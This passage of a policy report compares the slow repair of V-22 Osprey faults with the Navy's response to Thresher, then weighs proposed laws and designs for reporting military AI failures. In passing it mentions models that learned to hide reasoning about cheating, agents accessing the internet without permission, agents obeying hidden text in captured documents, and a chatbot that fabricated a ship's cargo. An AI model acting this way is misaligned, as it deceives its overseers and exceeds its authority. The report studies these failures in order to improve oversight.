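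One known failure in the V-22 is in the clutch that connects the engine to the gearbox. The clutch can slip and then suddenly grip again, which sends a violent surge of power through the transmission. The V-22 program first saw this in 2010 and classified it as a serious risk. It redesigned the clutch, ran tests and changed its guidance for pilots, but the slipping continued because engineers did not fully understand the cause, according to passages of the NAVAIR review quoted by The Air Current. In June 2022 the problem caused a crash that killed five marines. The program found an effective measure in 2023, when it limited how long the part could stay in service. A redesigned assembly is due in late 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* (2026).

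The other hazard is in the gears, where tiny impurities in the steel can start cracks. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025) notes that NAVAIR found 22 cases since 2006, three of them catastrophic failures. The program office did not formally assess the problem until March 2024, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Four months earlier, eight airmen had died when an Osprey crashed off Japan after a gear failed. Yet The Air Current had reported that unpublished risk assessments showed NAVAIR had known of the danger for more than a decade. The date of recognition therefore depends on whether it means when engineers noticed the hazard, when the office formally acknowledged it, or when pilots heard about it.

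| Hazard | Event to recognition | Recognition to fix | Fix to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding, after the loss of Thresher | Immediate, though joint tests had given an earlier warning | Depth limit at once; certification rules in just over eight months | No certified submarine lost since; audits continue |
| Osprey clutch | Recognized in 2010, when first seen | 13 years to an effective limit on the part's life; 17 to the planned first use of a redesigned part | Redesigned part still to come |
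| Osprey gears | First cases in 2006; known to engineers for over a decade; formal assessment in 2024 | Purer gears from January 2026 | Too early to tell |

The pattern extends beyond these two parts. In June 2025 the program had 28 unresolved hazards specific to the Osprey, with a median age of about nine years. Eight were classified as serious, and four of those had been open for ten years or more (Marine Corps Times, 2025). However, these ages overstate the usual time to a correction because they leave out the 45 hazards the program had closed, some perhaps quickly.

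### What the Osprey's operators did not share

GAO found that Osprey units in one service did not routinely receive hazard and accident reports from the other services, although they flew nearly the same aircraft. The services held no joint conference on Osprey knowledge and emergency procedures from 2020 until May 2025. They also had trouble sharing reliable maintenance data about the parts their aircraft had in common. Reviewers who checked logbooks for NAVAIR in early 2024 found more than 40 safety-critical components that had been used beyond their permitted life.

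A Marine officer told GAO that people relied on "underground" sharing between the services. An Air Force officer described getting information from friends in other units, because accident investigations could involve lawyers and delays. The Defense Department's safety rules already let privileged reports circulate internally, so the officers' main problem was probably slow procedure and caution, though such caution can limit sharing about as much as a ban would.

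Better sharing might have helped the crews, even though it would not have made the steel purer and the office that could order new gears already knew about the cracks. Moldafsky notes that the program office had not passed on the findings of earlier gearbox assessments, which left the services fewer opportunities to change their guidance and training. In the crash off Japan, the pilot kept flying despite several warnings. A crew that knew how quickly a cracked gear could fail might have landed sooner, although nobody can know whether this one would have.

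### Why the Navy moved faster in 1963

Part of the difference is in who had the authority to make changes. In 1963 the Navy alone ran all the submarines, so it could limit their depth at once, and its Bureau of Ships issued the certification rules. The Osprey office answers to three services with different missions, priorities and tolerance for risk. Reviews of the aircraft in 2001, 2009 and 2017 produced action plans, but none included a way to track whether anyone carried them out. The department accepted all five of GAO's recommendations in December 2025, but they were all still open in July 2026.

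NAVAIR blamed "limitations in material solutions, funding prioritization, and urgency". The Navy considered a major midlife upgrade for the Osprey in 2015 but did not go through with it. Sullivan's testimony does not give the cost of SUBSAFE, so the two programs' budgets are hard to compare.

The engineering was also harder. SUBSAFE mostly required people to do familiar work properly and prove it, whereas the Osprey is the first military tiltrotor and its engineers misunderstood the clutch for years. New gears also take time to make and install. The services receive 12 new gearboxes a month, and their 429 Ospreys each need two, so replacing them all would take about six years at that rate. A Marine general told Congress that every aircraft would have them by 2027. The next day NAVAIR gave dates of 2029 for the Air Force and Navy and 2033 for the Marine Corps, according to Defense One's *Another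 Osprey makes emergency landing as military rushes to fix elusive mechanical* (2026). Unless production speeds up, the later dates are more plausible.

Neither case isolates the effect of secrecy. Submarines are at least as secret as transport aircraft, yet the Navy responded to Thresher much faster. That could mean secrecy mattered little, or that strong authority made up for it. Congress held public hearings after the fatal accidents in both cases, so a lack of public attention cannot easily explain the difference. To measure the effect of secrecy, a researcher would need to compare two similar faults, one secret and one not, with similar budgets and managers.

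The starting points also differ. The count for Thresher starts with a disaster, while the clutch problem appeared 12 years before the crash that killed five marines. The Navy's record would look much worse if the count started with the shipyard's tests of Thresher's joints.

### Thirty days or several years

Software fixes can spread much faster than gearbox fixes. Replit announced new safeguards within two days of Jason Lemkin's post, and it did not have to visit customers to install them.

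Software on a military network generally needs an authority to operate, an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running it there. FedTech (2025) cites an industry working group's estimate that a first authorization takes six months to three years and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million. Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, also said the process takes months or years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate*. According to MeriTalk, an Agriculture Department official said the average across the federal government is 210 days, although his own department had sometimes needed only two months.

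Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets a goal of getting the newest models to military users within 30 days of their public release. The department's AI office must also report monthly on how quickly the strategy's main projects deploy their systems, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

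To meet the 30-day goal, officials want one office to accept another's security assessment instead of repeating it. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the strategy's demand for this reuse. Kirsten Davies, the current chief information officer, has also said she is overhauling the approval process. But CSET's *Outpaced*, a study from a Georgetown University research center, finds that reforms have barely addressed the first half of the process, which takes new commercial suppliers the most time. A company whose platform is already on the network may therefore meet the goal while a newcomer waits a year.

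The goal also concerns new public models, and its 30 days start when they are released. If a developer corrects only the version it made for national security customers, the 30 days never start.

The invented fault that caused 12 failures a year would keep causing them while a finished correction waited for approval. It would cause about one more failure during a 30-day wait, seven during a 210-day wait and 36 in three years. A 210-day wait is nearly as long as the 7.3 months that the first of six sealed programs took to notice the fault, so slow approval could do as much damage as keeping reports apart. The comparison is rough, because 210 days is an average for whole systems, and a new version of an approved model may pass much faster.

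Secrecy causes only part of this delay. Civilian agencies also wait months for approval, but classification adds separate networks, each of which may need its own approval. Administrators can sometimes respond to a failure without waiting for a new model. If an agent misuses a tool, they can remove the tool the same day, much as the Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive before it knew why Thresher had sunk.

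### When a fix counts as confirmed

A fast update can make a failure harder to see without stopping it. When developers penalized models for reasoning about cheating, the models learned to hide it, according to Ezell and colleagues. A developer who checked only the written reasoning would have concluded that the correction had worked. The Army's 2006 test likewise showed that new Patriot software had not ended the mistaken shootdowns.

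It is too early to tell whether the Osprey's new gears are more reliable. A risk assessment from December 2024 estimated that the purer steel would prevent 85 percent of the failures caused by impurities, which would still leave a "serious" risk. NAVAIR's commander later told Congress that the steel would cut the probability tenfold and reduce the risk to "medium", according to Defense.info's *The HASC V-22 Osprey Hearing*. An Osprey had a gearbox failure on February 3, 2026, and landed safely, but it was flying with an interim gearbox, so the incident is not evidence of how well the new gears work.

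It takes a long time to confirm that a rare failure has been eliminated. If failures occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt), which falls to 5 percent when rt equals 3. The 22 gear cases since 2006 amount to roughly one a year. If the whole fleet had new gears that were no better than the old ones, the chance of three years without a case would be about 5 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen tenfold, the services would need about 30 years without a case. Laboratory tests of the steel are quicker, but they cannot reproduce everything that happens in flight.

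The same arithmetic applies to an agent, with tasks in place of years. Suppose an agent gets one supply order in 1,000 wrong. After a correction, it would have to complete about 3,000 orders without the error before anyone could be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen at all. A developer with realistic test cases might run that many in a night, but a brigade that places 50 orders a week would need 60 weeks.

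If the department replaced the model every month, the brigade could never finish checking one version before the next arrived. A copy that stays unchanged on a secret network is easier to check in this respect than a civilian model that its vendor keeps updating. Twenty brigades that pooled their results could finish in three weeks, but only if they all ran the same version and someone had permission to see every brigade's orders.

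## Proposals for spreading lessons while keeping secrets

Congress may create an official with permission to see records from many units, such as the supply orders of twenty brigades. The House's annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 would have the defense secretary set up one department-wide program to collect and analyze reports of AI failures and coordinate corrections. One of the program's stated purposes is to identify recurring risks and failure modes, and no existing military channel is assigned to do this for AI.

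### What units would have to report

The program first appeared in May 2026 as section 1501 of a subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would add a section, numbered 2224b, to Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. Under the draft, an event is an incident if an AI system does at least one of four things:

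- It causes unintended operational, safety or security harm.
- It operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits.
- It materially degrades a mission's performance or reliability, in real use or in realistic conditions.
- It behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The wording about foreseeable harm covers near misses. An incident would not have to involve injury or property damage, so the program would cover many failures that the mishap rules leave out, such as a deleted deployment plan or a summary that describes a working radar site as abandoned. The secretary would also have to require reports of vulnerabilities, including any "systemic issue" in an AI system or a related component that could lead to unintended behavior. A catalogue tool that leaves out package sizes arguably fits that description even before anyone uses it to place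 an order.

By June, the version the committee sent to the full House, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had expanded the definition to include AI systems that ignore an operator's command to disengage and those that operate in a way that raises concerns about control and autonomy. It also renumbers the section as 1502 and extends the program's purpose to failures that arise from how people and machines work together. For example, if an analyst approves forty summaries without opening the sources, the fault lies partly in the model and partly in how the office uses it.

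The definition still depends on judgment, because words such as "materially" and "significant" would let a supply sergeant decide that 920 surplus oil filters don't count as an incident. Reporting must be "prompt", but neither version sets a number of days.

### From a report to a correction

The secretary would choose an official to receive the reports, put them in a standard form, look for trends and issue alerts. The bill makes no exception for compartments, so it appears to create a single common pool, which allowed an analyst to notice a fault soonest in the earlier model. But the secretary would also write the procedures for protecting classified information, and might allow the most restricted programs to send only a summary. That could be safer, since a complete pool would list the US military's known AI weaknesses in one place.

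The official would decide whether each report needs a department-wide, program-level or local response. Department-wide and program-level problems would get a coordinated response, which could include repairs, new tests or restrictions on use. A department-wide problem would also require a written plan, and someone would have to confirm that the plan's measures were in place before operational use continued. The bill prescribes no follow-up for local problems.

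A recurring fault usually looks local at first, so the official would have to reconsider old reports when similar ones came in. The bill allows this but does not require it. Commanders would also have a reason to resist the department-wide category, because it could interrupt their use of a system they depend on. Even if a fault were put in that category, the bill would require confirmation only that the measures, "if any", are in place, not that they work. A single brigade might need more than a year of orders to find out whether they do.

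The program must include a way to obtain and share relevant logs, system data and information about the model in time to analyze a failure. That would remove a large obstacle to reconstructing what happened, although the section on the program does not require units to keep the logs.

Another part of the June bill could help with the repairs by creating a registry of the versions, performance and security status of AI systems on the department's shared platforms. An official who found a fault could then look up which platforms still ran the faulty version. The department's AI office would also have to measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update these systems. Those measurements would supply some of the missing figures on how fast the military corrects AI failures, but not for systems that serve a single program or mission.

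### Protection for the people who report

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could use a protected process to report failures in good faith. The department could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone". This is a weaker promise than Denmark made to its aviation staff. A commander could still discipline the analyst for the forty approvals by using the agent's log as evidence instead of the analyst's report.

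The clause also prohibits only the department from retaliating. A contractor's engineer may be more afraid of their employer, which stands to lose the contract, and would have to rely on other whistleblower laws for protection against it. The bill does not require the department to keep the name of the person who reports from their superiors either, though the secretary could make that part of the reporting process.

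### An unclassified report to Congress

Each year from 2027 to 2031, the secretary would send the congressional defense committees a report with the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, how the official had categorized them, the main trends and the corrections. The June version adds a fuller account of any incident that killed or injured a US service member, including the system involved, the cause and what the department did about it. It does not require the same account when the victims are civilians.

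The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, where officials could put most of the details useful to an engineer. Even the unclassified report may not reach the public, because the section of law on the program does not require the department to publish it. The more general law on publishing reports made to Congress might apply, but critics say the department broke that law when it took down its weapons test reports.

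The program is not yet law. The House committee approved the defense bill by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, according to MeriTalk, and the full House passed it by 216 to 212 on July 22, according to LegiScan's *US HB8800* (2026). The official record of the House-passed version lists section 2224b among the laws it refers to. This suggests that the program stayed in the bill through the floor amendments, but the list does not show whether the program's wording changed. The Senate has its own defense bill, and both chambers must pass a compromise before it can go to the president, so the program could still be changed or dropped.

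### What developers would have to tell the department

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill, would place reporting duties on companies. It would add a reporting clause to the department's contracts with suppliers of frontier models, including contracts already in force. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill, S. 4656, on June 2.

Suppliers would have 72 hours after discovery to report the theft or attempted theft of a model's weights, attempts by foreign adversaries to get sensitive information, supply-chain compromises, and tampering with, for example, training data or system prompts. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or newly discovered "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorized actions. The department would pass the reports to at least six recipients,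 including its AI office, Cyber Command and a National Security Agency center for AI security. It would also have to notify the two armed services committees within seven days of receiving a report or discovering an incident itself.

These deadlines might have mattered in the Hugging Face case. More than a month before the breach, OpenAI staff had seen agents access the internet without permission. Under S. 4656, the company might have had to tell the department about that behavior within a week if a reasonable person would have considered it important. Officials who used OpenAI's models could then have checked their own agents before the attack.

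But the information flows mainly from the developer to the department, and the bill's reporting section doesn't require the department to tell a developer how its model failed in the field. If the department discovered that a model had deceived its operators on a classified network, it would have to tell the armed services committees within a week, but the company that could retrain the model might never find out. Ordinary mistakes, such as the misread time zone that sent a tanker five hours early, would probably not have to be reported by either side.

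The House program would let the official share logs with a developer but would not require it. Congress could require officials to send the developer a description of any failure the model might have contributed to, within 30 days for example. Officials would still need somebody at the company with the right clearance. They could also withhold the description, citing the protection of classified information, as S. 4656 already allows for its own reports.

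S. 4656 goes further than the House program on records. Before deploying AI in its most consequential uses, such as support for lethal targeting, the department would need logs and retention rules good enough for a later investigation. An agent that orders parts might not fall into this category, so the brigade could still lose the log of the agent's mistake.

### What worries contractors

The law firm Wiley Rein, which advises government contractors, objected to the May draft of the House program. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* calls the draft's definitions "incredibly broad" because they cover not only cyber incidents but also harms that the draft does not define. It is also unclear who would have to report. Companies might hesitate to show the government unfinished models, since every weakness in an early version could become a reportable vulnerability. The June version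 made the definition even broader.

The firm also thinks the protection from retaliation may be weaker than contractors hope. The department could cancel a contract because an agent failed and deny that the company's honest report of the failure was the reason. The program's section also does not protect a company from lawsuits over what it reports. Wiley Rein's clients have an interest in lighter rules, but a company that expects reporting to hurt it may look less carefully for failures.

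The number of reports could be manageable. If 1% of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users each reported one failure a year, the official would receive 17,000 reports, or about 47 a day. NASA received more than six times as many from civil aviation in 2023. But NASA has analysts to screen its reports, while the section creating the House program sets aside no staff or money.

### Reports without the operational details

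A report can often leave out the secret and keep the lesson. In the tanker case, the original log might name the aircraft, the air base, the unit it was due to refuel and the hour. A stripped version could read: "When a message gives a time without a time zone, the agent assumes universal time. Telling it to ask prevents the error." An airline and a special access program could use this version equally well.

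But the developer would want to rerun the failure, and the stripped version contains nothing to run. A cleared engineer could invent an unclassified example, such as a message asking for office furniture to be delivered at nine o'clock, with no time zone given. If the commercial model makes the same mistake, the developer has a test case for future versions. If it does not, the cause may lie in the military copy, its tools or its data, and the engineer can look there next.

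Someone still has to strip the secret details from each report and have the authority to release the result. A paraphrase of a secret document normally stays secret, and officials may classify a system's vulnerability even if nothing in the report identifies an operation. An enemy could also learn from a stripped report that agents obey hidden text in captured documents, and exploit that flaw. The department could give such a report to the developer first and publish it after the developer fixes the flaw. A large collection of stripped reports would raise the compilation problem again, because it could show which tools the military relies on and where they are weak.

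### What Britain publishes

After a serious accident, Britain's Ministry of Defence can convene a service inquiry. A panel establishes what happened and recommends ways to prevent a repeat, but does not assign blame. The ministry has published many of the reports online, with sensitive passages blacked out.

Two of these inquiries concerned the Watchkeeper, an army drone that can land itself. One crashed in Wales in October 2014 and another in England in November 2015. In both cases, the panels found that the drone's computer had registered contact with the ground while the aircraft was still in the air. This is close to the explanation an engineer would need after an agent's failure, because it identifies the false information that led the software to take the wrong action.

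The ministry has also published an inquiry into a much more secret aircraft, an F-35B stealth fighter that fell into the sea while taking off from the carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth in November 2021. The panel concluded that a protective cover left in an air intake caused the engine to lose power. The finding does not depend on the aircraft's secret sensors or software, and any air force that flies the F-35 could use it.

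These reports show that publication is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it speeds up corrections. The Watchkeeper reports came out in 2016, too late to warn the second crew, and the F-35B report took almost two years. All three cases were crashes, which the ministry could hardly have hidden. An agent's false intelligence report would be easier to hide because it leaves no wreckage, and explaining the error might mean describing the intelligence the agent misread.

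### An investigator with clearances

An independent investigator could examine what officials will not publish. It could do for military AI agents what the National Transportation Safety Board does for civil aircraft, but it would need security clearances, access to every relevant classified compartment, complete logs, and the power to demand documents from both the vendor and the military. Its published findings could leave out the secret evidence behind them.

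The House program does not create such a position. Its official would work for the defense secretary, who could give the job to the AI office that runs GenAI.mil and Agent Network. That office knows the systems well, but it would be judging its own products while under orders to spread them quickly. The Navy's SUBSAFE program avoids this conflict by letting independent officials stop a certification.

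To be independent, an investigator must also control the scope of the investigation. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked the outside investigators to study only one week. A military investigator should at least be able to choose the period it studies and, as METR and Redwood Research could, tell the public whether the redactions hid anything important.

The department would still decide what the investigator could release, and could threaten to withdraw a clearance. A small staff would probably focus on a few serious cases. It might explain why an agent recommended a strike on the wrong building but never look into the oil filters, unless someone first noticed that dozens of brigades had the same problem.

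### Secrets with an expiry date

Failure reports could also become public automatically after a set time. As written in 2009, Executive Order 13526 requires officials to choose a date or event for declassification when they classify something. If they cannot settle on an earlier one, the usual period is ten years, and they can extend it to 25. If a developer replaced its model every four months, it would go through 30 versions in ten years, and the report would be mostly of historical interest by then. The B-29 accident report in the Reynolds case came out in the 1990s, decades after the Air Force had retired the bomber.

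Officials could release a report on an AI failure once the repair has reached every network that ran the faulty version. This would often work better than setting a release date. Computer security researchers also allow time for repairs before they publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, generally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, which gives the company a reason to hurry.

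If release depended only on the repair, a slow repair would prolong the secrecy. The Osprey's redesigned clutch, for example, is due 17 years after the program first saw the problem. A rule could limit secrecy to 180 days and require a senior official to justify any extension in writing. Officials might still sign extensions routinely, and some would be justified because a copy of the model in a small compartment could still have the fault. Neither kind of rule would help the commands that need the lesson in the first week, or be of much use if nobody had kept the log.

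### The Chinese ship report under these rules

The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo would almost certainly have qualified as an incident under the House program. Troops were preparing to board the ship, so the chatbot's mistake could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The definition covers all AI systems, so the chatbot would be included even if it was not an agent. Special Operations Command, where the analyst worked, is part of the department, so it would have had to report the event promptly.

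The official would need clearance for the intercepted communications that the analyst gave the chatbot. Analysts elsewhere use similar tools, so a department-wide response would make sense. The written plan might require that every intelligence report mark claims that came from AI and that a person check each one against its source. But the bill would also require the department to confirm those measures before "continued operational use", and it is unclear whether that would mean suspending one chatbot at one command or every similar tool in the department. An official who feared having to suspend every tool could choose a program-level response, and analysts outside Special Operations Command might then not receive the warning.

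Congress might learn little about the event from the annual report. Because nobody was hurt, the department could count it as one near miss in a summary of trends instead of describing it separately. The developer would learn of it only if the official decided to share it.

An unclassified version could have said that a chatbot had misidentified a ship's cargo from a manifest and other intelligence, that an analyst had used AI to turn the answer into a standard report, and that readers could not tell where the central claim came from. It would not have needed the ship's nationality, its location or the planned boarding. The other designs would have added different information:

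| Design | What it could have added | What it would have left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4656 | Notice to the armed services committees within seven days of discovery | A lawyer could argue that the department already knew chatbots make things up, so the behavior was not new |
| Stripped report with an invented manifest | A test that the developer could run on its current model | The invented manifest might not reproduce an error that depended on the intercepts |
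| Cleared investigator | An explanation of why the chatbot misread the cargo | The most useful part of the explanation might have to stay secret |
| Timed declassification | The original exchange between the analyst and the chatbot, for outside researchers | Other analysts would have needed the warning long before then |

The House program would also have missed some of the earlier fabrications that CNN's source described, if they occurred in intelligence agencies outside the Defense Department. The CIA, for example, would have no duty to report to the new official. Even with every report from its own commands, the department could mistake the ship case for the first of its kind.
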